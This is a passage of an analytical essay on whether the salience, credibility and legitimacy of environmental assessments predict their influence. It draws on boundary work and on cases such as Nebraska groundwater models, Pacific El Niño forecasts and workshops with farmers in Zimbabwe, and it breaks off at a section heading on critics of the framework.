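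The cod case suggests that the condition is too strong if taken literally. How many audiences an assessment must satisfy depends on whose cooperation the decision requires. Managers could set catch limits without the inshore fishermen's agreement, so the assessment had to satisfy only the managers to affect that decision. A treaty, by contrast, needs the consent of many governments, and a voluntary limit on pumping groundwater needs the consent of many farmers.

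Cash and colleagues claim only that thresholds exist, not where they lie. This leaves room for circular reasoning, because if users ignored an assessment, a researcher can always conclude that some quality must have been too low. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the three judgements separately from the assessment's influence, as later studies have tried to do. The project's cases are also poorly suited to isolating one threshold. In Jakarta and in India, users had reasons to doubt both relevance and fairness, and in Newfoundland the unfair procedure was also the technical error. The cases are good evidence that sound science and expert effort are not enough, but weaker evidence that one low score prevents influence when the other two are high.

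### Why the minimums move

Cash and colleagues found that the minimum levels of salience, credibility and legitimacy vary between issues and change as an issue develops. A likely reason is that users have to commit more as they get closer to acting on an assessment.

To put a problem on the political agenda, scientists mainly need officials to take it seriously. At that stage nobody has proposed closing a factory or dividing the costs, so few people have reason to ask who chose the authors. Cash and Clark credit the Villach assessment with moving the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the policy agenda in the mid-1980s. Once governments began to negotiate over who should cut emissions, developing countries cared much more about who had written the assessments, and a level of participation that had been acceptable was no longer enough.

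An assessment has to meet other, higher minimums to influence local action. A global average that persuades a diplomat doesn't help a farmer decide what to plant in one field, so the information must be more specific to remain salient. It also has to come through people the farmer trusts. Clark and colleagues found what they call tentative evidence that salience, credibility and legitimacy are particularly hard to maintain from the global to the local level.

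By the late 1990s, managers of several groundwater districts in Texas had concluded that they needed to limit pumping from the High Plains Aquifer. But they had weak links to university researchers and to state and federal experts, and they lacked information good enough to convince local people that regulation was worthwhile or to show which limits would work best. General evidence that the aquifer was shrinking might have put the issue on the agenda, but farmers told to pump less would want to know what difference it would make in their district.

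The minimums do not always rise in the same order. The organisers of the US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups of interested people, who helped choose the questions, which served salience and legitimacy. Later, when credibility mattered most, they gave more of the work to selected experts. An assessment that ends with one report has little chance to adjust to such changes. Partly for this reason, Biermann recommended that assessors who want influence in developing countries set up continuing processes that can adapt, like the IPCC, rather than single efforts like the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

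## Why do the three qualities conflict, and how does boundary work balance them?

An organiser who wants to raise an assessment's salience, credibility or legitimacy above a user's minimum has to change something about the assessment, such as who takes part, which questions they answer or who approves the draft. Almost any such change affects more than one of these qualities, and it can raise one while lowering another.

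### How a gain in one quality can cost another

Suppose a ministry asks a panel of toxicologists whether to restrict a pesticide that may harm bees. The panel meets in private, and nobody doubts its independence. But the toxicologists work out what dose kills a bee in the laboratory, while the minister needs to know what farmers would spray instead. The panel's isolation protected its credibility but made its assessment less salient. Beekeepers, who had no seat on the panel, also think the process was unfair.

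The ministry therefore adds farmers, beekeepers and the manufacturer. The farmers raise the question of substitutes, which makes the report more useful to the minister. The beekeepers know the hours when their bees visit the crop, so the toxicologists can correct their estimate of how much pesticide the bees encounter. So far the wider membership has improved the report's salience, credibility and legitimacy. But some beekeepers object to the manufacturer's presence, and outsiders suspect that the company has softened the conclusions. If every group also insists on a chapter about its own concerns, the minister may struggle to find the answer about substitutes.

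Cash and colleagues describe effects like these between every pair of qualities, and each effect can go either way:

| Attempt to raise | Effect on | Why it may fall | Why it may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Credibility | Contact with decision makers makes the science look political | Local people add knowledge of the place |
| Salience | Legitimacy | Some users object to the inclusion of others | More users have a say |
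| Credibility | Salience | Isolated scientists lose touch with users' questions | Scientists from other disciplines ask different questions |
| Credibility | Legitimacy | Organisers exclude sceptics and people without credentials | Experts from neglected groups or countries join |
| Legitimacy | Salience | A broader agenda drifts away from what a particular user needs | New participants bring their own decisions to the table |
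| Legitimacy | Credibility | A process open to all interests looks political | Participants contribute different kinds of knowledge |

The table doesn't help an organiser predict which effect will be larger. That depends a good deal on what the newcomers are allowed to do. Beekeepers who supply observations improve the estimate, but a manufacturer that can veto a sentence gives readers a reason to distrust the report, even if the company never uses the veto.

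In principle, one report can be relevant, sound and fair. These qualities conflict in practice because organisers can change only a few things about an assessment, each change affects several qualities, and users on different sides of a dispute react differently to the same change. For example, giving a pesticide manufacturer a seat on the assessment panel may reassure farmers but alarm beekeepers.

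### From drawing the line to managing it

Boundary work means drawing, keeping and bridging the lines between science and decision making, and between disciplines, places and levels of government. When the sociologist Thomas Gieryn wrote about it in the early 1980s, he considered only how scientists draw and defend the line.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists persuade the public that science differs from other intellectual activities and what they gain by it, whereas philosophers had long argued over what the difference is. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London. British scientists then had few paid posts and poor facilities, and Tyndall wanted more public support for them. He had to compete for esteem with the Church and with engineers.

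The Church still called national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to test whether prayer worked by having the nation pray for one hospital and comparing its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal set off a furious debate about whether clergymen or scientists should explain disease. Engineers posed a different problem, because their steam engines worked and many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had built them without help from science. Tyndall stressed the practical and experimental side of science when he compared it with religion, and its theoretical side when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn concluded that scientists define the boundary of science differently depending on whom they face and whether they seek authority, resources or freedom from political interference.

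Scientists who advise governments still want to keep the line between science and politics, because readers are more likely to trust results if they believe politics had no part in them. Politicians want it too, as Cash and colleagues point out, because their own authority comes from representing the public. If a minister let a panel of toxicologists decide whether to ban a pesticide, the decision would no longer rest with someone accountable to voters. Yet scientists who want officials to use their work also have to cross the line, or they won't learn which questions matter.

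Sheila Jasanoff, who later co-edited one of the Harvard project's books, applied the idea to regulation by studying the scientists who advise American agencies on matters such as toxic chemicals. Suppose an agency knows that a high dose of a chemical causes tumours in rats and must estimate the risk to people from a low dose. Expert advisers choose the method of extrapolation if it counts as science, but officials choose it if it counts as policy, so both groups have a stake in where the line between science and policy is drawn. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff argued that advisers often achieved more by negotiating that line with the agency than by insisting on strict separation.

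The political scientist David Guston then described organisations that do such negotiating as their regular work. In 1999 he published a study of the office at the US National Institutes of Health that patents and licenses inventions by the institutes' scientists. He called it a boundary organisation, meaning a body that works between producers and users of knowledge and answers to both. Because both groups depend on it, each has a reason to let it settle where research ends and politics begins, so they don't have to argue the point every time.

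The Harvard researchers extended the idea beyond science and policy. An economist and a climatologist who build a forecast together, or a state geologist and a farmer, have some of the same difficulties as a scientist and a minister. The boundaries between them are useful because specialists who share methods and jargon can work quickly and check each other's results, but the same jargon makes it harder for anyone else to join in.

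As a result, "boundary work" now often means cooperation across the line between science and policy, which is nearly the opposite of Tyndall's campaign. *Applying gene flow science to environmental policy needs* uses the term for formal procedures through which scientists and decision makers interact, and cites Gieryn, whose 1983 article was about the rhetoric scientists used to keep rivals out.

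### What go-betweens do

In their 2003 paper on sustainability, Cash and colleagues grouped the tasks of boundary work as communication, translation and mediation.

Communication has to go in both directions and start early. *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on eruption warnings, explains that scientists and officials often differ over what counts as reliable evidence, a convincing argument or a fair procedure. They are unlikely to discover these differences from a finished report, and by then it is too late to do much about them.

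Translation includes replacing jargon, but probabilities are often harder to convey. Seasonal forecasters commonly divide past seasons into a dry third, a middle third and a wet third, each with a 33% chance before any forecast. Suppose they put the chance of a dry season at 45%, a middling one at 30% and a wet one at 25%. A farmer may hear this as a forecast of drought and plant only hardy, low-yielding crops. But if the forecast is well calibrated, about 55 of every 100 such seasons will not be dry. A go-between has to explain this to the farmer, and also tell the forecasters that the farmer would rather know when the rains will start. Anthony Patt and others tried such explanations in workshops with farmers in Zimbabwe.

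Mediation is necessary because people who understand each other perfectly may still want different things. Farmers, for example, may want to keep pumping water that officials want to conserve. A mediator can't remove that conflict but can get both sides to agree on who decides what. Cash and colleagues describe the aim as a selectively permeable boundary, which lets users' questions reach the scientists but keeps out political pressure on the results.

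Go-betweens are easier to trust if they answer to both sides. An adviser whom only the state can dismiss has little reason to listen to farmers, and the farmers know it. If a local board and a university can each withdraw support, the adviser has to consider both. This can be uncomfortable for the adviser, but outsiders can check the arrangement and treat it as evidence of fairness.

Shared products also help. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer called them boundary objects in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional scientists worked with the same specimens for different reasons. In environmental policy, the shared product may be a map, a forecast, a computer model or the assessment itself. A water manager on Guam can use a climate forecast to decide how to allocate water this month, while a climatologist uses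 it to test ideas about the Pacific. They can improve the forecast together even if they have different purposes and value different qualities in it.

In *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2016) studied natural resource programmes at an international network of agricultural research centres. They found that participation, accountability and boundary objects were especially important. They also concluded that different forms of boundary work need different support, so an organiser can't simply copy an arrangement that worked elsewhere.

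Involving users only at certain stages can also ease the conflict between the qualities. Users can help set the questions, leave the analysis and peer review to experts, and return when it is time to decide how to report the results, as in the US National Assessment. In the pesticide example, the ministry could let the manufacturer and the beekeepers comment on the questions and supply data, while only the toxicologists interpret the data. The separation is never complete, because experts make choices during the analysis that affect users, and some critics doubt that anyone can separate science from politics at all.

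Plant breeders at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico had to decide how much of their work to share with farmers. Conventional breeders had kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that losing standard conditions would damage their scientific credibility. Some of the resulting crops grew better in the greenhouse than on the farm, tasted wrong or didn't store well. The breeders distinguished four stages: selecting source plants, developing traits, developing varieties and evaluating them. Scientists can do all four alone, share all four with farmers, or involve farmers only in the final evaluation. Farmers who join only at the end may find nothing worth choosing, but sharing every stage makes the trials harder to standardise. The centre was still experimenting when Cash and colleagues described it in 2002, so the case illustrates the options but offers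 no evidence about which is best.

Boundary work takes time, and Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues (2016) observe in *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* that the people who do it are often undervalued because they are neither ordinary researchers nor users. A university may reward the hydrologist who publishes a model and overlook the person who spent ten years persuading farmers to help build it.

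### Groundwater models in Nebraska and Texas

In parts of the Great Plains, farmers have pumped water from the High Plains Aquifer much faster than rain replaces it. Anyone who wants to regulate pumping needs to know how a particular rule would affect the water level. Hydrologists estimate this with computer models, but a model of the whole aquifer is too coarse for a decision about one district.

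In southwest Nebraska, a water management district covering several counties has worked on this with the local county extension agent since the 1970s. Extension agents are advisers who bring university research to farmers. Cash and colleagues describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A group of farmers joins district and state water managers in choosing the questions. They may ask how much more slowly the aquifer would shrink under a cap on pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat.
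2. The district's technicians measure the water level in local wells, and University of Nebraska researchers help to make data from across the state comparable.
3. Scientists at the US Geological Survey, the federal agency for earth science, contribute the complex modelling and their knowledge of how the local water connects to the rest of the aquifer. University researchers add the economics and the farming.
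4. The scientists submit their work to peer review, and the managers and farmers use the model to compare possible rules.
5. The results and new local developments, such as an increase in hog farming, raise further questions, and sometimes bring in new participants.

The district manager and the extension agent act as brokers throughout. They pass questions to the modellers, explain the answers and negotiate the limits of the scientists' role. Neither can serve only the farmers or only the state for long, because each is accountable both locally and to outside institutions. A locally elected board can dismiss the manager, who must also comply with state regulations that agencies and courts enforce. The extension agent answers to local representatives and to an academic department.

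The arrangement raises salience because the users choose the questions, and peer review protects credibility with scientists. The well measurements probably persuade farmers more than peer review does, because farmers can compare the model with the water level on their own land. The process is more legitimate because all these groups take part and each can hold the brokers who oversee it to account. Bringing farmers in could have damaged credibility if they had also been able to edit the results.

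In the late 1990s, the Texas districts that wanted to limit pumping had no usable models and no such brokers to connect them with experts in universities and agencies. By the end of the decade, their managers had begun to build relationships with those experts themselves.

The brokers probably helped, but the states' laws also differed. Texas treats groundwater as the landowner's property, whereas Nebraska treats it as a public resource that landowners may use. Texas managers therefore found it harder to justify any limit on pumping and perhaps had less reason to commission a model. Effective brokers may also appear where local people are already willing to regulate, in which case that willingness explains both the brokers and the models. Cash and colleagues compare the districts on whether they had produced information that managers could use, not on whether Nebraska's models saved any water.

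### El Niño forecasts and the loading dock

Scientists have often assumed that if they publish sound results, somebody will use them. Cash, Borck and Patt (2006), in *Countering the 'loading dock' approach to linking science and decision making*, compared this to a factory that leaves its goods on the loading dock and waits for someone to collect them. The scientists choose a question, analyse it and publish the results without asking who will use them or whether anybody wanted them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment came close to this pattern, since its organisers consulted governments only when the report was nearly finished.

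This model appeals to scientists because it protects their independence, requires little beyond the research and suits careers that depend on publication. It can work when users have their own experts. A power company with staff meteorologists may be able to turn a raw climate forecast into an estimate of electricity demand, but a small island's water department or a farmer with two hectares usually can't adapt the forecast to their own needs.

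Strong El Niño events in the early 1980s and early 1990s encouraged scientists to develop forecasts that could warn of drought months ahead. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center (PEAC) began work in 1994 to make these forecasts useful in Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands with ties to the United States. (El Niño is the warm phase of the El Niño/Southern Oscillation cycle, or ENSO.) The centre was a partnership between the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and agencies responsible for water, agriculture and emergencies.

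PEAC's staff held regular meetings and workshops with island managers, farmers, emergency officials and people in the fishing industry. They explained what El Niño could do and asked what the users needed to know. A water manager might want to know when a drought would start, or how the flow in one stream would change. Islanders supplied rainfall and streamflow records, which modellers combined with their large-scale forecasts. The resulting forecast could differ from one side of an island to the other. Users then suggested how to improve the next one.

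The local records made the forecast more accurate for a particular place and more believable to people who knew the streams. PEAC also had to satisfy both sides to survive, because NOAA could hold it to its funding contracts and island managers could stop dealing with it if the forecasts didn't help them.

Southern Africa had climate scientists and forecasts but no organisation that connected researchers, weather observers and users in this way. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which NOAA funded at Columbia University in New York, took on part of the role but struggled as a foreign organisation. Shardul Agrawala, Kenneth Broad and colleagues, who studied the institute in 2001, thought it needed closer links with local institutions, which could give the use of forecasts a legitimacy that the institute might not achieve alone. Other researchers found that forecasts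 reached farmers too late, that farmers didn't know how to interpret them, and that many might lack the means to act on them.

Better boundary work could deal with the delay and the confusion. It would do much less for a farmer who understands the forecast but can't afford different seed. PEAC also had an easier job because it served small populations through fairly few agencies, while forecasters in southern Africa had to reach very many farmers across several countries. The contrast between the two regions therefore overstates what a boundary organisation could have achieved on its own.

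Forecast use may instead vary because El Niño affects some places more predictably than others, and forecasts help little where its link to local weather is weak. *Investigating El Niño-Southern Oscillation and society relationships* (2015), a review of how people use the forecasts, finds that use is low where the link is weak, but that a strong link doesn't guarantee use. Use also varies by sector, and is highest in agriculture, lower in water management and lowest in health. The reviewers attribute part of this variation to institutions that work between science and society, which supports the Harvard interpretation with broader evidence than two regions can provide.

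A more recent programme put its go-betweens inside the region from the start, setting up regional hubs that help governments use satellite data to manage water. According to *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, the hubs gained legitimacy from being based in respected regional institutions, credibility from working with leading scientists and salience from involving users in designing the services. These three measures were largely separate, so the organisers could strengthen one quality without weakening the others much, although they had to pay for all three.

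### Embeddedness, boundary spanning and learning

The Harvard project identified three institutional features that affect how users judge an assessment: embeddedness, boundary spanning and provision for learning. The institutions behind an assessment can have too much or too little of each.

Embeddedness is how far the organisation that will use an assessment also carries it out or controls it. If an assessment is not embedded enough, assessors lose touch with the decision, as happened in the Global Biodiversity Assessment. If it is too embedded, everyone else suspects that the organisation has ordered the answer it wanted. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen suspected this of the cod scientists on the fisheries department's advisory committee. Cash and colleagues conclude from their work on fisheries that closer ties generally make managers more likely to accept the science, but can make other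 people less likely to accept it if they consider the managers politicised.

How closely scientists should be embedded with decision-makers therefore depends on who has to be convinced. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* includes scientists who work within resource management agencies among the arrangements that help agencies use science. This makes sense when the agency can act alone, because its own scientists hear about a decision before anyone has written a formal request for research, but less sense when the agency needs the consent of people who distrust it. The IPCC is somewhere in between, because governments agree the outline of each report and approve its summary line by line, but scientists, most of whom work elsewhere, write the chapters.

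Boundary spanning is the extent to which an institution connects the groups on either side of a boundary. Too little leads to the loading dock failure. If the groups mix too much, readers can't tell which statements rest on evidence and which on bargaining. The International Whaling Commission's scientists ran into this problem once they began advising on what members should catch. Nebraska's brokers avoided it by clearly defining the scientists' role, so that farmers could question the model's assumptions but not rewrite its results.

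Provision for learning lets assessors find out what went wrong and change their methods or questions. They need to do this because the problem may change. Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues give the example of malaria, where mosquitoes evolved resistance to insecticides and parasites to medicines. An assessment that gave good advice on malaria control could become misleading after some years even if it contained no mistakes. A panel that publishes one report and disbands can't correct it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which has advised governments on North Atlantic fisheries since 1902, has had time to open up its decision making, bring scattered branches of research together and hold meetings where managers and scientists review the research programme.

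Too much change is also a problem. Suppose fisheries scientists estimate a stock at 100,000 tonnes one year and, after adopting a new model, at 80,000 tonnes the next. Managers can't tell whether the fish have declined or only the estimate has. If the scientists rerun the first year's data with the new model and get 82,000 tonnes, most of the apparent fall came from the change of method. Without such a check, a government that dislikes a catch limit can blame the model, and negotiators may reopen points they had settled. Noelle Eckley Selin, one of the project's researchers, titled her 2002 article on assessments for international negotiations *Dependable dynamism*, which describes the mixture of stability and change that negotiators need.

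Organisers cannot work out from any of this how much of each feature to aim for. Cash and colleagues admit that they "have yet to identify a successful formula for this balancing act". They claim only that people who consciously balance the three qualities across all the boundaries that matter are more likely to influence action than people who ignore the problem. Even that is hard to check from case studies, because a researcher who already knows that a project succeeded can usually find signs of careful balancing in it, and may not look as hard for them in a project that failed. In a fairer test, someone would rate the boundary work before anyone knew whether the assessment had influenced a decision.

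## Do the three qualities predict influence when it is measured?

The Harvard researchers mostly studied assessments whose outcomes they already knew. Usually one researcher per case used interviews and documents to judge both how users had regarded the assessment (the supposed cause) and what changed afterwards (the supposed effect). The researchers did not use a common scale for either.

### What the project's cases could test

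In a case study, a researcher who follows one issue for a decade can find out who read an assessment, when they changed their minds and what else was happening. Comparing cases can also rule out some explanations. If two governments receive the same report and only one uses it, the text alone can't explain the difference. But the governments will also differ in wealth and politics, and a handful of cases can't separate the effects of these differences.

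The threshold claim is that an assessment can't influence users who find it too low in salience, credibility or legitimacy. It allows three of the four possible combinations of ratings and outcome:

| Outcome | All three qualities reach the user's minimum | At least one falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment influences the user | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Assessment does not influence the user | Allowed | Allowed |

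The Global Biodiversity Assessment and the early IPCC in India each had little influence and at least one weakness. They illustrate the claim that an assessment needs all three qualities to be influential, but they could not have refuted it, because the claim allows for failures of every kind. Only an influential assessment that its users had judged irrelevant, unsound or unfair could refute it. The project did study influential assessments, but the case researchers re-examined them for the three qualities after the team had begun to suspect that all three mattered, and researchers can usually find some sign that users thought a successful assessment was fair.

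Later evaluators had similar difficulties. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) examined the strengths and weaknesses of past assessments whose aims were like those of the US climate science programme. It added cases but did not apply a stricter test. *Evaluating the impacts of global environmental assessments* states that there is no widely accepted procedure for comparing how such assessments perform. It proposes that organisers map how their activities are meant to affect policy, and that all assessments report a common set of performance measures.

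### Keeping the cause apart from the effect

Suppose a ministry cites an assessment. A researcher infers from the citation that officials found the assessment relevant, then reports that it had influence because it was salient. This is circular, because the citation is the evidence for both the salience and the influence. To test the claim, the researcher needs separate evidence of what officials thought of the assessment, preferably from before they used it.

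*From regional climate models to usable information* turns the claim into a definition by calling climate information usable if it is sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. The definition is reasonable, but no evidence could contradict it, and people may still not use information that meets it.

McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, used the three qualities as their measure of influence because effects on decisions are hard to demonstrate. They emailed a survey to 510 Dutch council members and heads of policy departments about local trials of ways to adapt to climate change. In one trial, engineers cut through the front row of coastal dunes to let natural processes restore the area behind. Of the 164 people who replied, 96 had heard of their local trial and 74 answered enough questions to be included. These 74 rated 14 trials on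 a scale from 1 to 5.

Since a high rating counts as influence by definition, the survey can't show whether high ratings lead to influence. It does show which kinds of trial earned them:

| Who ran the trial | Trials | Responses | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, largely apart from policy makers | 5 | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| A group open to anyone who wanted to join | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
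| Policy makers and allies promoting a particular solution | 6 | 35 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The expert-run trials came last on all three qualities, although McFadgen and Huitema had expected them to be the most credible. Openness doesn't seem to have made the other trials less credible, though the evidence for the open design comes from only three trials. Officials also gave significantly higher ratings on every quality when their own organisation had started the trial. They may have known more about it, or approved of it because it was theirs.

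White, Wutich and colleagues (2010), in *Credibility, salience, and legitimacy of boundary objects*, asked people to judge WaterSim, a computer model of water supply and demand around Phoenix, Arizona, at an early stage, when its developers could still change it. The team contacted all 308 people on the attendance list of a water conference and took the first 62 who agreed to come, so the sample probably favours people with time for the model or an interest in it. In two-hour sessions, participants saw the model's projections under current trends, a long drought and faster population growth.

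Before any group discussion, each participant typed answers to three questions. These asked what they thought of the technical evidence, how relevant the model was to their needs, and whether the presentation was fair, unbiased and respectful of stakeholders' values. The researchers then counted favourable and critical statements:

- Of 292 statements about credibility, 51% were critical and 24% favourable.
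- Of 108 statements about legitimacy, 42% were critical and 42% favourable.
- Only 32 statements concerned salience, and 84% of these indicated that the model would need changes, such as results for smaller areas, before it met the participants' needs.

These figures give more weight to participants who talked more, whether they were critical or supportive. The answers to separate questions also overlapped, so they may not reflect separate judgements. For example, one participant thought it would be disrespectful to leave out Native American claims to water upstream, but a model that omits a large claim on a river may also be inaccurate.

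The researchers worked at the university that built WaterSim, which makes their unflattering results easier to believe. The developers revised the model in response, and preliminary results from a second round of sessions suggested that the changes addressed important concerns. But White and colleagues did not measure whether anyone later used WaterSim to make a decision. If they had followed the 62 participants for a few years, they could have checked whether the harshest critics ignored the model.

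### Is legitimacy the best predictor?

Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016), in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, measured and compared policy impact in 15 cases from around the world. In each case, the Natural Capital Project, a conservation research partnership, had used the same software to estimate the benefits people receive from nature, such as a mangrove's protection against storms. According to the University of Vermont, where two of the researchers worked, the data came from surveys of decision makers and expert reviews, and the outcomes included new coastal preservation laws and better protection for species.

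Posner and colleagues found that legitimacy was more often associated with impact than credibility or salience was. Decision makers were more likely to see the research as unbiased and representative when the scientists had met landowners, conservation groups or businesses. The study is the most direct statistical support for the project's view that good science is not enough to influence decisions.

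However, fifteen cases are very few for comparing predictors. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of credibility or salience. There is also about a 14% chance that at least one of three unrelated predictors will pass by luck when none has a real effect. McKenzie recalled in an interview for the Natural Capital Project's *Why Social Science is the Key to Changing Everything* that people had warned the team against a quantitative approach because so many things affect a decision. McKenzie also worked for the organisation whose impact the team was measuring.

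A quality can be necessary for impact but only weakly correlated with it. The 15 cases shared an organisation and a scientific tool, so their credibility may not have varied much. If users in all 15 found the science credible enough, credibility couldn't explain why some cases had more impact than others, even if no case would have had an impact without it.

A strong correlation also doesn't make a quality necessary. Suppose users consider 10 assessments fair and 10 unfair, and 7 of the fair ones influence policy, compared with 3 of the unfair ones. Legitimacy would be a good predictor, but the three influential assessments that users considered unfair would show that influence doesn't require it. Posner and colleagues' result therefore supports the importance of legitimacy but doesn't show that an assessment needs all three qualities.

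We also don't know whether people's opinions of an assessment formed before or after it had influence. Posner and colleagues studied cases where the impact, large or small, had already happened, and an official who has written a study into a coastal plan has a reason to call it fair. Posner's other work suggests that an assessment can itself change opinions. Posner (2015), in *The impact of ecosystem services knowledge on decisions*, followed a project in California to see how it affected decision makers. Slides by Posner, *The Impact of Ecosystem Services on Decisions*, report that such assessments made people more likely to see the benefits of nature as relevant to their work, which would make salience partly a result of the assessment.

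Officials sometimes use a study to justify what they already believe. McKenzie, Posner, Tillmann and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making*, call this strategic use. An official who does this may sincerely rate the study as fair and relevant. A survey would then record a highly legitimate study with a large impact, even though the decision would have been the same without it.

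Favourable politics could also raise both an assessment's ratings and its impact. In *Honest advocacy for nature*, interviewees attributed the influence of the Lawton Review, an assessment of England's wildlife sites, partly to a favourable moment in policy, as well as to its rigorous science and use of language. A government that already wants a new conservation policy is likely to think well of a report that supports one.

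Comparing more closely matched cases removes some of these rival explanations. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* compares how the World Health Organization's malaria programme developed policies on two ways of giving children preventive drugs. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded the studies of both. The researchers interviewed 29 people, including the foundation's staff, scientists and advisers, and found that they viewed one process negatively and the other positively. The disease, the funder and the policy-making body were the same in both cases, so none of these can explain the contrast on its own. But the interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, after the programme had issued both policies, so what happened to each policy could have affected how people remembered the process.

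The results also depend on what researchers count as impact. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) examined 22 cases of land and water management in Europe and Latin America. Nobody used the knowledge as an impartial way to settle a choice between policy options, but people in most cases learned something from it. Dick and colleagues (2018) surveyed practitioners in 27 cases, and those in 13% of the cases reported a change in action. If direct effects are this rare, a small study that counts only changed decisions will have few successes to explain. Counting learning too would add successes, but people may report learning from research simply because they liked it.

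### Forecast workshops in Zimbabwe

The Zimbabwe study had a comparison group. Its background was a forecast issued in September 1997, during a strong El Niño. According to Patt's account, published by Tudor Rose, the forecast gave Zimbabwe's main rainy months a 50% chance of below-normal rain, 35% of near-normal and 15% of above-normal. The media warned of catastrophic crop failures, and many farmers planted only a small part of their land, some because they couldn't get credit. The rains were near normal, and people accused the weather services of misleading them, even though the forecast had given that outcome a 35% chance.

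Farmers could now doubt the forecasts' credibility. They could also suspect that the forecasts served the bankers who had restricted credit, which is a problem of legitimacy. A national forecast also contained little information about their own village. Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata designed workshops to deal with these problems.

They first tested whether farmers could use probabilities at all. Almost 100 farmers bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green, with a larger prize for green, so the best strategy was to bet on green every time. At first almost everyone placed some bets on red, but by the end of the session almost half bet only on green. Many farmers could learn to use odds with practice, so the confusion about the 1997 forecast was at least partly the result of poor explanation.

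From 2000 to 2004 the team held yearly workshops in four farming communities. With help from agricultural advisers and community leaders, they invited about 50 farmers, chosen to be representative, to each workshop. The farmers discussed the last season and their traditional signs of rain. The researchers then presented the forecast, which was only days old, and answered questions. The advisers suggested which crop varieties to plant and when.

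After the 2003 and 2004 seasons, interviewers collected usable data from 495 households, sampled at random within each community. Some households had members who had attended a workshop, and others did not. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) calls this a controlled study, but sampling households at random for a survey does not randomly assign farmers to workshops. In two communities the attendees were unusually good farmers, so the researchers could not compare them fairly with the rest.

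In the other two communities, the groups appeared similar. Most farmers who had attended a workshop said that the forecast had changed their decisions, compared with roughly 10% of those who had heard it some other way. The Tudor Rose account describes this as a fivefold increase. The researchers had run the workshops themselves and ended each with a meal, so some farmers may have exaggerated their use of the forecast out of politeness, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

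The harvest results come from a different comparison, between farmers who said they had acted on the forecast and those who had not. The researchers measured each farmer's harvest against that farmer's own past yields:

| Season | Advantage of farmers who used the forecast | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, poor rains | 3.6% | Not significant |
| 2004, near-normal rains | 18.7% | Significant at the 90% level |
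| Both years | 9.4% | Significant at the 95% level |

The comparison with past yields accounts for lasting differences in soil and skill, but not for luck or money in a particular year. A family that could afford better seed in 2004 might have found it easier to follow the forecast and would have harvested more anyway. The harvest figures are therefore weaker evidence than the difference in forecast use.

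Neither result separates the effects of salience, credibility and legitimacy. The workshops delivered the forecast sooner, explained the odds, invited questions, related the forecast to local signs and added planting advice. Farmers said they trusted the forecast more after they could ask about it, but the researchers did not rate the three qualities separately and compare the ratings with later use. The study is good evidence that the whole package increased use, but it doesn't show which part mattered most or whether the workshops would have failed without any one part. Some farmers used the forecast without attending a workshop, so attendance wasn't necessary for use.

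### What would refute the threshold claim

An assessment would refute the claim if it influenced people who had themselves judged it deficient in salience, credibility or legitimacy. The northern cod assessments guided managers while inshore fishermen rejected them, which shows only that users can disagree about an assessment.

Nobody appears to have documented a clear counterexample in which users' judgements were recorded in advance, though some cases come close. Central and East European officials followed the acid rain assessments partly to learn what they would have to do to join the European Union. A report could tell them this even if they doubted the science or thought the process favoured Western Europe, and it would then have influence despite low credibility or legitimacy. But there seems to be no survey of what the officials thought, so they may have considered the assessments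 sound and fair.

The World Resources Institute's ranking of national emissions fits the claim less well. Agarwal and Narain rejected the ranking as unfair, but it led them to reframe the question of who was to blame. The project counts a change of framing as influence, so the ranking influenced two readers who considered it illegitimate.

A defender of the threshold claim could reply that the ranking failed to persuade them and that influence should mean acceptance of an assessment's findings. That restriction is reasonable, but the project deliberately chose a wider definition. The threshold claim looks false if provoking opposition counts as influence. Researchers who decide not to count it have to exclude it from their measures everywhere, including in cases that make assessments look successful.

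A fair test could begin with the questions White and colleagues asked. Before an assessment appears, researchers would decide which users to follow, what rating counts as too low and what change would count as influence. They would collect ratings after users had read the assessment but before they acted on it. Later, someone who hadn't seen the ratings would judge whether the assessment had influenced those users. No study published since 2020 appears to have done all this for a large assessment.

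Such a test would have to cover many assessments. If researchers examined a random sample of 15 influential assessments and found none that was low in any of the three qualities, up to about 18% of all influential assessments could still be exceptions, at the 95% confidence level. A single well-documented exception would refute the strict claim, but low salience, credibility or legitimacy could still make influence less likely.

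## What do critics say the framework gets wrong or leaves out?

Researchers who use the terms salience, credibility and legitimacy don't agree on what they mean, and the threshold claim can't be tested fairly until they do. Other critics accept the definitions but doubt that these are the right three qualities, that organisers can produce them deliberately, or that they make much difference when an assessment has powerful opponents.

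### Three words with several meanings

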